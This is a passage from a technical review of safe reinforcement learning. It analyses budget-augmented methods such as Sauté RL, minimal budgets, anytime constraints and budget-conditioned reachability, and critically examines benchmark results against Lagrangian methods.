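The remaining budget can also matter for an average-cost constraint when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) study agents that train in a simulator and then act in a real environment that differs from it. They consider every set of transition probabilities within a certain distance of the simulator's. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over these models and must keep its worst-case expected cost within budget.

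For ordinary average-cost constraints, a stationary randomised policy that ignores the budget can be optimal. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this fails in the robust problem. In their small example, put in terms of costs, a robot first passes through one of two corridors at random. The busy corridor has a reward and a cost of 1, and the quiet one has neither. The robot then chooses between an action with a reward and a cost of 1 and an action with neither. The budget is 1. Each corridor has probability 1/2 in the simulator, but the true probability may be up to $\epsilon$ higher or lower.

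A robot that sees its remaining budget takes the rewarding action only after the quiet corridor. Its reward and cost are then both exactly 1, whatever the probabilities are. A robot that does not see its budget must choose the free action with a fixed probability $q$. The worst case for cost is a busy corridor with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, so the constraint is

$$\tfrac12 + \epsilon + (1 - q) \le 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \ge \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

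The worst case for reward is the opposite, a busy corridor with probability $1/2 - \epsilon$. The guaranteed reward is therefore at most

$$\tfrac12 - \epsilon + (1-q) \le 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.8 instead of 1. The robot has to prepare at once for two worst cases that can't both be true. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero, the gap shrinks to zero, consistent with the classical theorem.

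Ganguly and Ghosh prove that policies based on the time step, the physical state and the remaining budget are sufficient. They use no penalty, because in the robust problem the Lagrangian max-min form may not have the same solution as the constrained one. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each combination of state and remaining budget, it solves a small linear program that maximises the worst-case reward subject to a constraint on the worst-case cost. The function they apply to the budget left at the end determines which constraint is enforced, as the shape of the penalty does in other methods. Using the leftover budget itself gives an average-cost constraint, and using an indicator of whether it is negative gives a chance constraint.

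They state that on the order of $SAH^5/\epsilon^2$ simulator samples, where $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated error, are enough to keep both the lost reward and the excess cost to at most $\epsilon$. This holds for two of the three distance measures they consider; for the third, the number of samples also depends on the smallest transition probability. The number of budget levels does not affect the main term in the sample count, since the agent already knows how its remaining budget changes, but it does increase the computation.

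However, the algorithm imposes a stricter condition than the original constraint, which limits only the expected cost from the start. The algorithm requires the expected future cost to fit the remaining budget in every situation. Where that is impossible, it ignores cost and maximises reward. The probability of such situations is not always negligible, although Ganguly and Ghosh say it is. Suppose the robot has a budget of 2 and reaches the junction with a cost so far of either 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. Always taking the detour gives a mean cost of 1.5, which meets the original constraint. The algorithm would take the shortcut in both cases, because the shortcut's cost of 2 fits the budget after a cost of 0, and no action can bring the total back within budget after a cost of 3. The mean cost would then be 3.5, which is over the budget.

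On a simulated river with six islands, the algorithm converged in about 50 iterations and stayed within the cost limit, while two competing methods took nearly 500 iterations to meet the limit. All three reached about the same reward. In a second, randomly generated environment with ten states, the algorithm was again faster but occasionally went over the limit during training.

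## Whether the remaining budget is enough

A robot with 3 units of its safety budget left enters a crowded one-way corridor. Crossing takes five seconds and uses 1 unit per second. The remaining budget turns negative in the fourth second, but the violation was already certain when the robot went in. Sauté RL's test, $z \ge 0$, detects a violation only once it has happened. To avoid one, the agent must know how much more budget it will need, which depends on where it is and what it can do next.

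### The minimal budget

The minimal budget $b(s)$ of a state is the smallest remaining budget from which some policy can still avoid a violation with certainty. Write $b(s,a)$ for the same quantity when the first action is $a$. After that action the new balance is $(z - l)/\gamma_l$, and it has to cover the minimal budget of every state that might follow. With finitely many states, this gives

$$b(s,a) = l(s,a) + \gamma_l \max_{s':\,P(s' \mid s,a) > 0} b(s'), \qquad b(s) = \min_a b(s,a).$$

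This looks like a Bellman equation for costs, except that a maximum over the possible next states replaces the average. Suppose an action has a cost of 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state that requires a further budget of 0 or one that requires 4. Without discounting, the average would give $1 + 2 = 3$, but the minimal budget is $1 + 4 = 5$. It would still be 5 if the second state had a probability of one in a million.

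Under Sauté RL's infinite penalty, the best achievable value is $-\infty$ exactly when the remaining budget $z$ is below the minimal budget $b(s)$, so an exact critic would encode $b(s)$. A trained critic has to infer $b(s)$ from later penalties, which in the corridor means propagating them back from the fourth second to the entrance.

Castellano and colleagues compute the minimal budget directly. In their setting each step causes either 0 or 1 unit of damage, there is no discounting, and every policy eventually reaches a final state. Their operator turns one table of budgets $k(s,a)$ into another:

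$$(\mathcal{T}k)(s,a) = \max_{s':\,p(s' \mid s,a) > 0} \Big[ \mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The minimal budget is a fixed point of this operator, meaning that applying $\mathcal{T}$ leaves it unchanged.

It is not the only one. Adding the same number to every entry of a fixed point gives another fixed point. The final state shows why: it leads only to itself at no cost, so its equation is $k = k$, which any number satisfies. Castellano and colleagues prove that the minimal budget is the smallest fixed point and that applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly, starting from zero everywhere, converges to it. After $n$ rounds the table holds the least damage that the agent can guarantee over the next $n$ steps, so the values rise towards the minimal budget from below and never pass it. (With a cost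 discount factor below 1, the final state's equation becomes $b = \gamma_l b$, which only zero satisfies, and the problem of several fixed points disappears.)

Some minimal budgets are infinite. Suppose a stuck robot each second either takes one unit of damage or escapes, with equal probability. Its expected damage is only 1, but no finite budget is certain to be enough, so the iteration's estimate rises through 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The iteration can stop once the estimate exceeds the number of states, because a finite minimal budget is never larger than that. A policy that could repeat the same damaging transition would have no upper limit on its damage, so a policy with a finite limit can suffer damage only when it moves to states from which it never returns.

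If the minimal budgets $k_*(s,a)$ are known, the agent needs no penalty. The policies that never exceed the budget are exactly those that choose only allowed actions, meaning actions with $k_*(s,a)$ no greater than the remaining budget. The recursion guarantees that any state reached by an allowed action also has at least one allowed action. The agent can therefore ignore all other actions, along with every state that needs more than the whole budget, and maximise reward over the remaining states and actions.

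### Learning it from samples

Because only the possibility of a transition matters, the agent doesn't have to estimate any probabilities accurately. It needs a list of the transitions that can occur and of those that can cause damage. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and they assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\mu$. An outcome then stays unseen in $N$ samples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N \le e^{-\mu N}$. Adding this up over all states, actions and outcomes shows that the list is complete with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if, for each state and action,

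$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2S^2A}{\delta}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.01$, about 1,430 samples of each state-action pair are enough, or roughly 570,000 in total. The bound doesn't depend on the task's length or on a desired accuracy, unlike the usual bounds for learning a near-optimal policy.

However, this result depends mostly on the assumption about $\mu$. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the requirement is over 14 million samples per pair, and in practice nobody knows $\mu$ beforehand. A missing outcome can only lower the maximum in the recursion, so an incomplete list gives minimal budgets that are too small and makes unsafe actions look safe.

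### Anytime constraints and their hardness

The minimal budget determines which actions are safe, but the agent still has to find the combination of safe actions that earns the most reward. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) shows that this can be very hard. It studies anytime constraints, which require the cost so far to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. An anytime constraint is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint on the total cost when costs are nonnegative, but stricter when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels.

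An optimal policy for this problem never has to be random, unlike one for an average-cost constraint. If a policy is certain to stay within budget, so is every action it takes with positive probability. The agent can therefore always take the best of those actions.

The hardness comes from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. A task with a single state can express this problem if the agent takes or leaves one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The agent's problem is therefore NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, and no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size.

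Adding the cost so far to the state doesn't remove this difficulty, because the number of different totals can be huge. With items that weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every subset has its own total, so $H$ items give $2^H$ totals. McMahan and Zhu call the largest number of totals possible at any one step the cost diversity, $D$. Their exact method builds the augmented MDP forwards from the start, adding only the pairs of state and total cost that the agent can reach by actions that can't immediately break the budget. Planning then takes time of order $HS^2AnD$, where $n$ is the number of possible costs of a single action. Some of the pairs can still be dead ends, where the remaining budget is positive but below the minimal budget, so every action might exceed it. Planning backwards from the end rules these out.

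For many practical tasks, $D$ is small. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, a 100-step episode has at most 1,001 possible total costs. More generally, the exact method takes polynomial time if the number of binary digits in each cost grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

McMahan and Zhu criticise Castellano and colleagues for focusing on minimal budgets, since the problem remains NP-hard even with a budget of 1. The objection applies when damage can take values of arbitrary precision, because dividing every weight by the limit then turns any knapsack problem into one with a budget of 1. When damage is either 0 or 1 and there is a single budget of 1, the remaining budget has only two possible levels, so planning is easy.

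A second budget makes the problem harder, because even finding a policy that meets both constraints is NP-hard. For example, a robot may have to do a series of jobs of different sizes and draw the energy for each from one of two batteries. If each battery holds exactly half the total energy required, the robot has to divide the job sizes into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. With a single budget and nonnegative costs, finding a safe policy is much easier because the agent can always choose the action with the smallest minimal budget. With two budgets, there may be no smallest pair, since a state may be safe with (3, 1) or (1, 3) left but not with (2, 1).

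McMahan and Zhu relax the budget, because accepting a lower reward doesn't help when it is hard to find any feasible policy. They round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so the recorded total over $H$ steps is at most $H\ell$ too low. With $\ell = \epsilon/H$, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget and never exceeds the budget by more than $\epsilon$. For a budget of 10, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the unit is 0.005 and about 2,000 budget levels are enough. The computation takes polynomial time for a fixed number of budgets, as long as no single cost is enormous, and McMahan and Zhu show that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

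If the true cost must never exceed 10, one can run the same algorithm with a budget of $10 - \epsilon = 9.5$. The guaranteed reward is then only the best possible with a budget of 9.5, which can be far lower than the best possible with 10. For example, if the only rewarding action costs exactly 10, the strict version earns nothing.

In tests on random knapsacks of up to 50 items, the relaxed and strict versions earned nearly the same even in the worst of ten trials, so neither lost much there. The exact method needed about a minute for 15 items, while the relaxed version handled 100 items in 2 seconds. But these timing tests used budgets of 15 and 100 and weights between 0 and 1, so all the items always fit and the constraint never mattered. The tests measure how the computation grows with the number of totals.

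### When noise rules out certainty

The minimal budget can also be too large to be useful. Sootla and colleagues cite Gaussian transitions as meeting their continuity assumption, but these transitions can even make the almost-sure problem impossible to solve.

Consider a robot on a line that chooses a target at each step and lands at the target plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every position beyond some boundary is hazardous, and each step there uses 1 unit of the safety budget. A Gaussian distribution gives positive probability to every interval, so whatever targets the robot chooses, it may land in the hazard on all 200 steps of an episode. The minimal budget is therefore 200, the most an episode can use, and no policy can satisfy the almost-sure constraint with a smaller one.

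Yet the actual risk can be negligible. If the robot always aims four standard deviations short of the boundary, it enters the hazard on about 1 step in 32,000 and exceeds a budget of 2 in about 1 episode in 24 million. This policy still fails an almost-sure constraint, just as one that drives straight into the hazard does, because both have a positive probability of a violation.

Gaussian noise doesn't always have this effect. If only actions incur costs, as with fuel, the agent can avoid them by choosing a zero-cost action. Bounded noise is also harmless if the robot can keep far enough away. If the noise could never exceed three standard deviations, aiming four away would be perfectly safe. Feasibility then depends on whether extreme noise is impossible or just very rare, and we can't tell which from any realistic amount of data. The issue doesn't arise in the double-pendulum experiments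 with Sauté RL because the simulated dynamics are deterministic.

Sauté RL's optimality theorem doesn't apply when no policy is certain to stay within budget, but the problem with a finite penalty $n$ still has a solution. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the penalties begin, with $\tau = \infty$ if they never do. In a task without end, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t < \tau} \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \frac{n}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^\tau\big].$$

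The first term is the reward earned before a violation. The second is the probability of a violation, weighted so that earlier violations count more. The agent therefore trades reward against risk. As with the constant penalty of Jiang and colleagues, the optimal policy earns the most reward possible under a kind of chance constraint, and the user doesn't know the constraint's level beforehand. Here the constraint is a limit on $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$.

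For a single step past the hazard with a budget of 0, let the robot earn $10 - m$ if it aims $m$ standard deviations away from the boundary and lands safely, and $-n$ if it lands in the hazard. The best distance grows very slowly with the penalty:

| Penalty $n$ | Best distance $m$ | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | About 1 in 700 |
| 20,000 | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 5.2 | About 1 in 11 million |

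Choosing $n$ therefore means choosing how much risk to accept. Sootla and colleagues concede that almost-sure constraints can be too restrictive for some applications. Average-cost constraints can remain feasible under this kind of noise, and Yu and colleagues designed their bounded penalty for such constraints.

### Using the expected need instead

A per-step safety check can also work under noise if it compares the remaining budget with the expected need instead of the worst case. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) call this budget-conditioned reachability in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. The name comes from a control theory method that computes the states from which a system can stay safe indefinitely. They aim to satisfy an average-cost constraint without a Lagrange multiplier.

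Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, ignoring rewards, and let

$$Q(s,a) = l(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

be the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Reward and cost share the discount factor $\gamma$. The agent carries a budget $\delta$ (here no longer a probability) and may take only actions with $Q(s,a) \le \delta$. Because $V$ and $Q$ depend only on costs, the agent can learn them before it starts to maximise reward. In a Lagrangian method, by contrast, the cost estimate changes whenever the policy does.

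In a deterministic environment, $V$ is the minimal budget, and the agent can track its remaining budget exactly with $\delta' = (\delta - l)/\gamma$. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy then meets the budget if and only if it takes only allowed actions.

This scheme can fail when transitions are random. In the earlier example, an action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a state that needs 0 or a state that needs 4, with $\gamma = 1$. Since $Q = 3$, an agent with $\delta = 3$ may take it. Exact tracking then leaves a budget of 2 in both states. In the state that needs 4, this budget allows no action, but the agent still has to spend at least 4. In the other state, it may spend 2 unnecessarily. Its total costs can therefore be 5 and 3, an average of 4, which exceeds the initial budget of 3 and violates even the average-cost constraint.

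Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace exact tracking with a soft update:

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The new budget is the amount the agent is expected to need from the next state onward, plus any surplus it had before. In the example the surplus is zero, so the new budget is 0 in the low-cost state and 4 in the high-cost state.

| Update from $\delta = 3$ | Highest total via the cheap state | Total via the expensive state | Mean |
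|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 | At least 5 | At least 4 |
| Soft | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The soft update keeps the average at 3, but half of all trajectories cost 5. In general, substituting the definition of $Q$ gives

$$l(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\delta'] = \delta,$$

so the current cost and the expected future budget always add up to the current budget. It follows by induction that the expected cost from any point on is at most $\delta$. The update also ensures that $\delta' \ge V(s')$, so the agent always has an allowed action. Together these facts prove that every policy restricted to allowed actions meets the average-cost constraint, provided that some policy can meet it.

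This guarantee does not extend to single trajectories, even when the agent could easily have kept all of them within budget. With $\delta = 5$ in the same example, exact tracking leaves 4, which is enough in both states. The soft update passes on a surplus of 2, so the remaining budget becomes 2 in the low-cost state and 6 in the high-cost state, and a trajectory's total cost can reach 7, which exceeds the original budget of 5. The starting budget varies similarly. If half the episodes start in a state that needs 0 and half in one that needs 10, an overall limit of 8 becomes a budget of 3 for the first state and 13 for the second.

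The scheme is stricter than the average-cost constraint requires. In the one-off choice between a crowded corridor with a cost of 50 and an empty one, the optimal policy under a budget of 25 chooses each with equal probability. Budget-conditioned reachability never allows the crowded corridor, because $Q = 50$ exceeds the budget, so the agent receives no reward. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their method can exclude policies that satisfy the constraint when randomness is involved.

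Their extension to several budgets has a more serious gap. It checks each budget separately, so it treats a state as safe if the agent could stay within each budget when the others are ignored. Suppose a robot has no energy or time left in its budgets, and its only choices are to use one unit of energy or one unit of time. It could avoid using energy by using time, and avoid using time by using energy, so the state passes both checks. But it can't avoid both, so no action is allowed.

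### Results from fixed datasets

Brahmanage and Kumar apply the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data. Their algorithm, BCRL, first estimates $V$ and $Q$ from the recorded costs. For each recorded step, it then draws a random budget $\delta$ of at least $Q(s,a)$, computes $\delta'$ and trains a policy that takes the budget as input. Every recorded step remains usable because a large enough budget makes any action acceptable.

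The trained policy has no explicit filter that blocks unsafe actions. Brahmanage and Kumar instead rely on the fact that offline methods tend to stay close to their training data, which contains only action-budget pairs that pass the check. The theorem doesn't cover the trained policy because it assumes strict compliance with the check and exact values of $V$ and $Q$.

Another weakness of the soft update in practice is that it uses only the predictions $V$ and $Q$, not the cost that the agent actually incurs. The agent therefore doesn't have to measure costs after training, but if the predictions miss a hazard, the budget doesn't go down when the agent runs into it.

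The main test covers 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning, with three cost limits per task. BCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all 38. On 16 of them it also had the highest reward among the methods that did so. The other methods in the main comparison, CDT, CAPS, CCAC and LSPC, can also adapt to different budgets. The averages below give normalised reward first and then cost as a multiple of the limit:

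| Method | Safety Gym (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41, 3.18 | 0.54, 1.07 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| LSPC | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |

Among the methods whose average cost is within the limit, BCRL has the highest average reward in each group. Its lead over CAPS is large in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, but only 0.01 or 0.02 in the robot tasks. CAPS stayed within the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks.

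As the theory suggests, a policy can be safe on average without being safe on every trajectory. On one button-pressing task, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some of the measured costs must have been far above the limit.

Whether the cost stays within the limit also depends on a parameter that controls how strongly the cost estimate leans towards the recorded actions with the lowest cost. Brahmanage and Kumar tried three values on eight tasks, and none kept the average cost within the limit on all eight. On a task with a rolling ball, changing the value from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the limit. Their main results use different values for different groups of tasks.

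Brahmanage and Kumar also use exact tracking for MetaDrive, which they describe as deterministic, and the soft update elsewhere. Both versions kept the average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, so the benchmark doesn't reproduce the failure of exact tracking in the small example. In a deterministic environment the two updates should be identical, yet in MetaDrive the soft version earned only 0.48 on average, against 0.69 with exact tracking. This is probably because the formulas agree only if the learned $V$ and $Q$ are consistent with each other, and errors in them directly affect the soft budget.

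A comparison in a small grid world, where the optimum is known, supports the theory more clearly. BCRL's underlying method matched the best possible reward when movements were reliable and fell slightly short of it when they were noisy. It met the average-cost constraint whenever any policy could.

The last test uses about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steers one ship through the most congested fifth of the scenarios while the other ships repeat their recorded routes. It receives a reward for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each step spent within 555 metres of another ship.

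| | Share of steps near another ship | Reached the destination | Average distance from the recorded route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

BCRL reached the destination most often of the learned methods, but it spent the most time close to other ships. Brahmanage and Kumar call the drop from 30% to 26% a meaningful improvement, although the captains completed every trip and BCRL failed on about one in eight. The test shows a reasonable balance between progress and distance from other ships, but it doesn't show whether the agent can keep to a budget, because they don't report how often a trip exceeded a cost limit. The recorded ships also can't react to the agent the way real ships would.

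## Measured performance against Lagrangian methods

Only experiments can show whether a network trained with Sauté RL's finite penalty keeps to its safety budget. In the original experiments, the trained agents nearly always did, though they earned slightly less reward than Lagrangian methods in some tasks. In later benchmarks, most of which place hazards at random, agents often exceeded the budget, and some were too cautious to do their task.

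### Pendulums

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds. They tested each resulting policy on 100 trajectories and scored it by the original reward.

The first task is to swing up a single pendulum with a safety budget of 30, where the cost depends on how long the pole spends in an unsafe range of angles. The Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC kept every test trajectory within budget. The Lagrangian versions and CPO all exceeded it on some trajectories. Sauté SAC did best overall, but SAC had wider networks than PPO and TRPO, and its results were worse with narrower ones. The model-based methods MBPO and PETS also stayed within budget with the Sauté wrapper, but they lost some reward. PETS was tested on only 25 trajectories per seed.

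Reward and safety conflict more sharply in the double pendulum task, because the unsafe range includes the upright position that the agent has to hold. With the first pole exactly upright, each step has a safety cost of 0.5, so a budget of 40 lasts 80 steps of a 200-step episode. The Sauté agents earned a total reward of about 80, at roughly 1 per step, which suggests that they balanced the poles until the budget was almost gone and then stopped. An agent can time this well only if it knows its remaining budget, which would explain why hiding the budget hurt performance so much in this task. Removing the penalty but leaving the remaining budget visible gave results similar to ordinary TRPO.

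Sootla and colleagues also varied the penalty $n$ on this task:

| Penalty $n$ | Reward: 5% quantile, mean, 95% quantile | Cost: 5% quantile, mean, 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5, 74.9, 86.7 | 32.5, 37.6, 39.7 |
| 10 | 64.3, 71.7, 83.0 | 36.8, 38.4, 39.5 |
| 100 | 72.7, 79.3, 91.2 | 35.9, 37.7, 39.7 |
| 1,000 | 80.2, 84.0, 89.2 | 37.1, 38.2, 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 67.2, 79.0, 86.7 | 36.9, 38.1, 39.5 |
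| 100,000 | 67.2, 76.4, 85.8 | 36.2, 37.9, 39.5 |

Even at $n = 0$, at least 95% of trajectories stayed within the budget of 40, so losing the remaining reward was apparently enough of a deterrent here. The table reports the 95% quantile, so it can't show violations that occur in fewer than 5% of trajectories, but Sootla and colleagues' plots show fewer outliers as $n$ rises from 0 to 100. Mean reward was highest at $n = 1{,}000$ rather than at the 200 used in their other double-pendulum experiments, though with five seeds the differences may be noise.

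### Reacher and Safety Gym

The other tasks are Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid a region, and two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, in which a robot called Point or Car starts at a random place and drives to a goal near a fixed hazard. The budget is 10 for Reacher and 20 for Point. Sootla and colleagues say they set the budget for the navigation tasks to the average cost of ordinary TRPO, which would make it about 20 for Car as well.

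Each cost entry below gives the mean, the 90% quantile and the 99% quantile.

| Method | Reacher reward | Reacher cost | Point reward | Point cost | Car reward | Car cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRPO | −60.85 | 18.15, 19.14, 19.36 | 2.89 | 16.18, 52.00, 55.08 | 2.96 | 19.88, 52.00, 68.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.35 | 4.51, 8.78, 9.12 | 2.77 | 0.19, 0.00, 0.00 | 2.81 | 0.22, 0.00, 0.00 |
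| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95, 11.69, 13.18 | 2.93 | 17.92, 52.00, 58.04 | 2.91 | 16.75, 53.00, 73.00 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | −61.15 | 6.44, 12.44, 14.85 | 2.96 | 19.21, 52.00, 55.05 | 2.91 | 16.65, 51.00, 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68, 10.02, 10.94 | 2.90 | 18.24, 52.00, 59.78 | 2.91 | 13.72, 48.00, 83.00 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | −60.91 | 7.81, 13.90, 17.41 | 2.90 | 0.93, 0.00, 33.02 | 2.72 | 1.02, 0.00, 39.00 |

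On Point, Sauté TRPO's return was 6% lower than Lagrangian TRPO's, and its mean cost was 0.19 rather than 19.21. The comparison is lopsided because ordinary TRPO had a mean cost of 16.18 without any constraint, so a limit of 20 on the mean gives a Lagrangian method nothing to correct. Its multiplier can stay near zero, which makes it behave like ordinary TRPO, as it does in the table. At least a tenth of Lagrangian TRPO's episodes cost 52 or more, which a constraint on the mean permits.

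The CVaR method is the more informative baseline. It constrains the average cost of the worst 1% of trajectories and does not observe its remaining budget. (Under the printed definition of CVaR, the chosen setting, $\alpha = 0.01$, would be almost the same as the mean, but the algorithm that Sootla and colleagues describe uses the worst 1%.) On Point, it reduced the mean cost to 0.93 and earned slightly more reward than Sauté TRPO. Most of the improvement in these two tasks therefore seems to come from the stricter constraint rather than from showing the agent its budget. That makes sense if a trip through the hazard typically costs around 50, because such a trip would exceed the budget however much of it remained, and the agent would only have to learn to go around. The CVaR method still had violations in at least 1% of episodes.

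Sauté TRPO also had some violations. On Car, its mean cost was 0.22 and its 99% quantile was 0, so at most 1% of episodes had any cost, and those must have averaged at least about 22. Some of them therefore exceeded a budget of 20. On Point, the same calculation gives an average of at least 19. If the costly episodes there cost 52, like those of the other methods, about 1 in 270 episodes was a violation. Separate tests of the trained policies also show a few violations on Safety Gym, along with a few episodes with very low reward, in which the agent apparently put safety ahead of the task. Most other episodes earned as much reward as with Lagrangian TRPO.

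The numbers in this table come from data collected during training, not from tests of finished policies. Sootla and colleagues chose this to match Stooke and colleagues' evaluation of PID control. The agents were still learning and exploring, which may account for some of the rare failures.

The Reacher column deserves less weight. According to Sootla and colleagues, none of the Lagrangian methods converged there. The costs are also puzzling. The published formula assigns 75 to 100 units to every step inside the unsafe region and nothing outside it, so no single episode could have a cost of 9.12. Either the formula contains a mistake or the quantiles describe averages over many episodes, in which case we could learn little from them about individual violations.

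The methods were also tuned unevenly. On Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues tuned Sauté TRPO and left Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their default settings. On the double pendulum and Reacher, they tuned only Lagrangian TRPO. They also report that considerable effort spent tuning the PID method brought little benefit.

### What a clean test can establish

Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe "with probability one" because no test trajectory exceeded the budget. A sample can't establish that. If violations have probability $p$, then $N$ independent trajectories contain none with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which gives approximately

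$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If 500 trajectories are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.6%. A policy that violates its budget once in 1,000 episodes would still produce 500 clean trajectories 61% of the time. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trajectories, ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million, and no finite number rules out every positive rate.

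The 500 trajectories aren't fully independent either, since they come from only five policies. The 0.6% applies to the average violation rate of those five. For any one policy, 100 clean trajectories are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. The sample size for estimating how often training produces an unsafe policy is five, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

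More testing would take little time in simulation. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks that runs on a graphics processor at up to about a million steps per second. At that speed, 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take half a minute. The paper's evaluation uses 128 episodes per policy and reports only the mean cost, which is common in the field. Tests of that size can reveal a policy that often fails, but they can't distinguish a violation rate of zero from one of 1 in 1,000.

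### Random hazards in Safety-Gymnasium

Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazard's position to avoid problems that no policy could solve. They note that Safety Gym tasks usually place hazards at random. A robot that starts among hazards may need a larger safety budget than it receives. However, fixed hazards also make the task much easier to learn, so the results may not carry over to tasks with randomly placed hazards.

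OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for the library's own version of Sauté RL on tasks described in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the velocity tasks, a simulated body runs forward and incurs costs for going too fast. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of positions (Goal) or touches a series of buttons (Button), and obstacles can include hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins.

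The table gives mean reward and then mean cost for five methods based on PPO, after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25. Simmer is a follow-up to Sauté RL that changes the budget during training. Early termination ends an episode when the budget runs out.

| Task | Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | Sauté | Simmer | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 3262, 12.1 | 3213, 14.3 | 2979, 16.8 | 2945, 16.2 | 2802, 0.2 |
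| HalfCheetah Velocity | 2946, 3.4 | 2838, 8.1 | 2901, 16.2 | 2922, 16.1 | 2447, 3.5 |
| Hopper Velocity | 962, 14.0 | 1713, 9.0 | 1651, 17.9 | 1700, 17.0 | 1643, 0.8 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 6624, 5.9 | 6579, 3.8 | 6401, 17.1 | 6402, 11.1 | 6321, 0.0 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 65, 28.0 | 91, 19.1 | 36, 3.4 | 78, 1.0 | 33, 24.2 |
| Walker Velocity | 2982, 13.5 | 2183, 14.1 | 2411, 18.9 | 3188, 17.1 | 2196, 7.6 |
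| Point Goal 1 | 13.0, 25.8 | 8.4, 25.7 | 7.1, 20.0 | 8.3, 25.3 | 16.0, 19.2 |
| Point Goal 2 | 2.0, 41.2 | −0.6, 48.4 | 0.8, 14.1 | 0.6, 12.4 | 6.1, 25.0 |
| Car Goal 1 | 13.3, 21.7 | 10.6, 30.7 | 7.1, 21.7 | 8.5, 19.0 | 17.9, 21.6 |
| Car Goal 2 | 1.6, 13.8 | 0.1, 23.5 | 0.9, 20.0 | 1.0, 27.3 | 6.6, 25.0 |
| Point Button 1 | 4.6, 20.8 | 1.2, 29.4 | −1.5, 22.6 | −2.0, 12.8 | 7.5, 24.3 |
| Point Button 2 | 0.9, 33.7 | 0.4, 28.9 | −1.4, 12.0 | −1.7, 7.9 | 6.9, 25.0 |
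| Car Button 1 | 0.3, 55.5 | −1.4, 14.6 | −1.7, 51.9 | −0.6, 49.1 | 4.5, 25.0 |
| Car Button 2 | 0.8, 47.9 | −1.6, 40.0 | −1.9, 47.3 | −1.3, 52.3 | 4.9, 25.0 |

The velocity results fit the theory well. Sauté PPO's mean cost is within the limit on all six tasks, with a standard deviation below 2.5 on each, while the Lagrangian method's standard deviation ranges from 4 to 19. But Sauté PPO's reward is 2% to 45% lower than the Lagrangian method's on five of the six tasks. The reward gap is largest on Swimmer, where the Lagrangian method exceeds the cost limit. In these tasks the cost depends almost entirely on the agent's own speed, so it is easy to predict.

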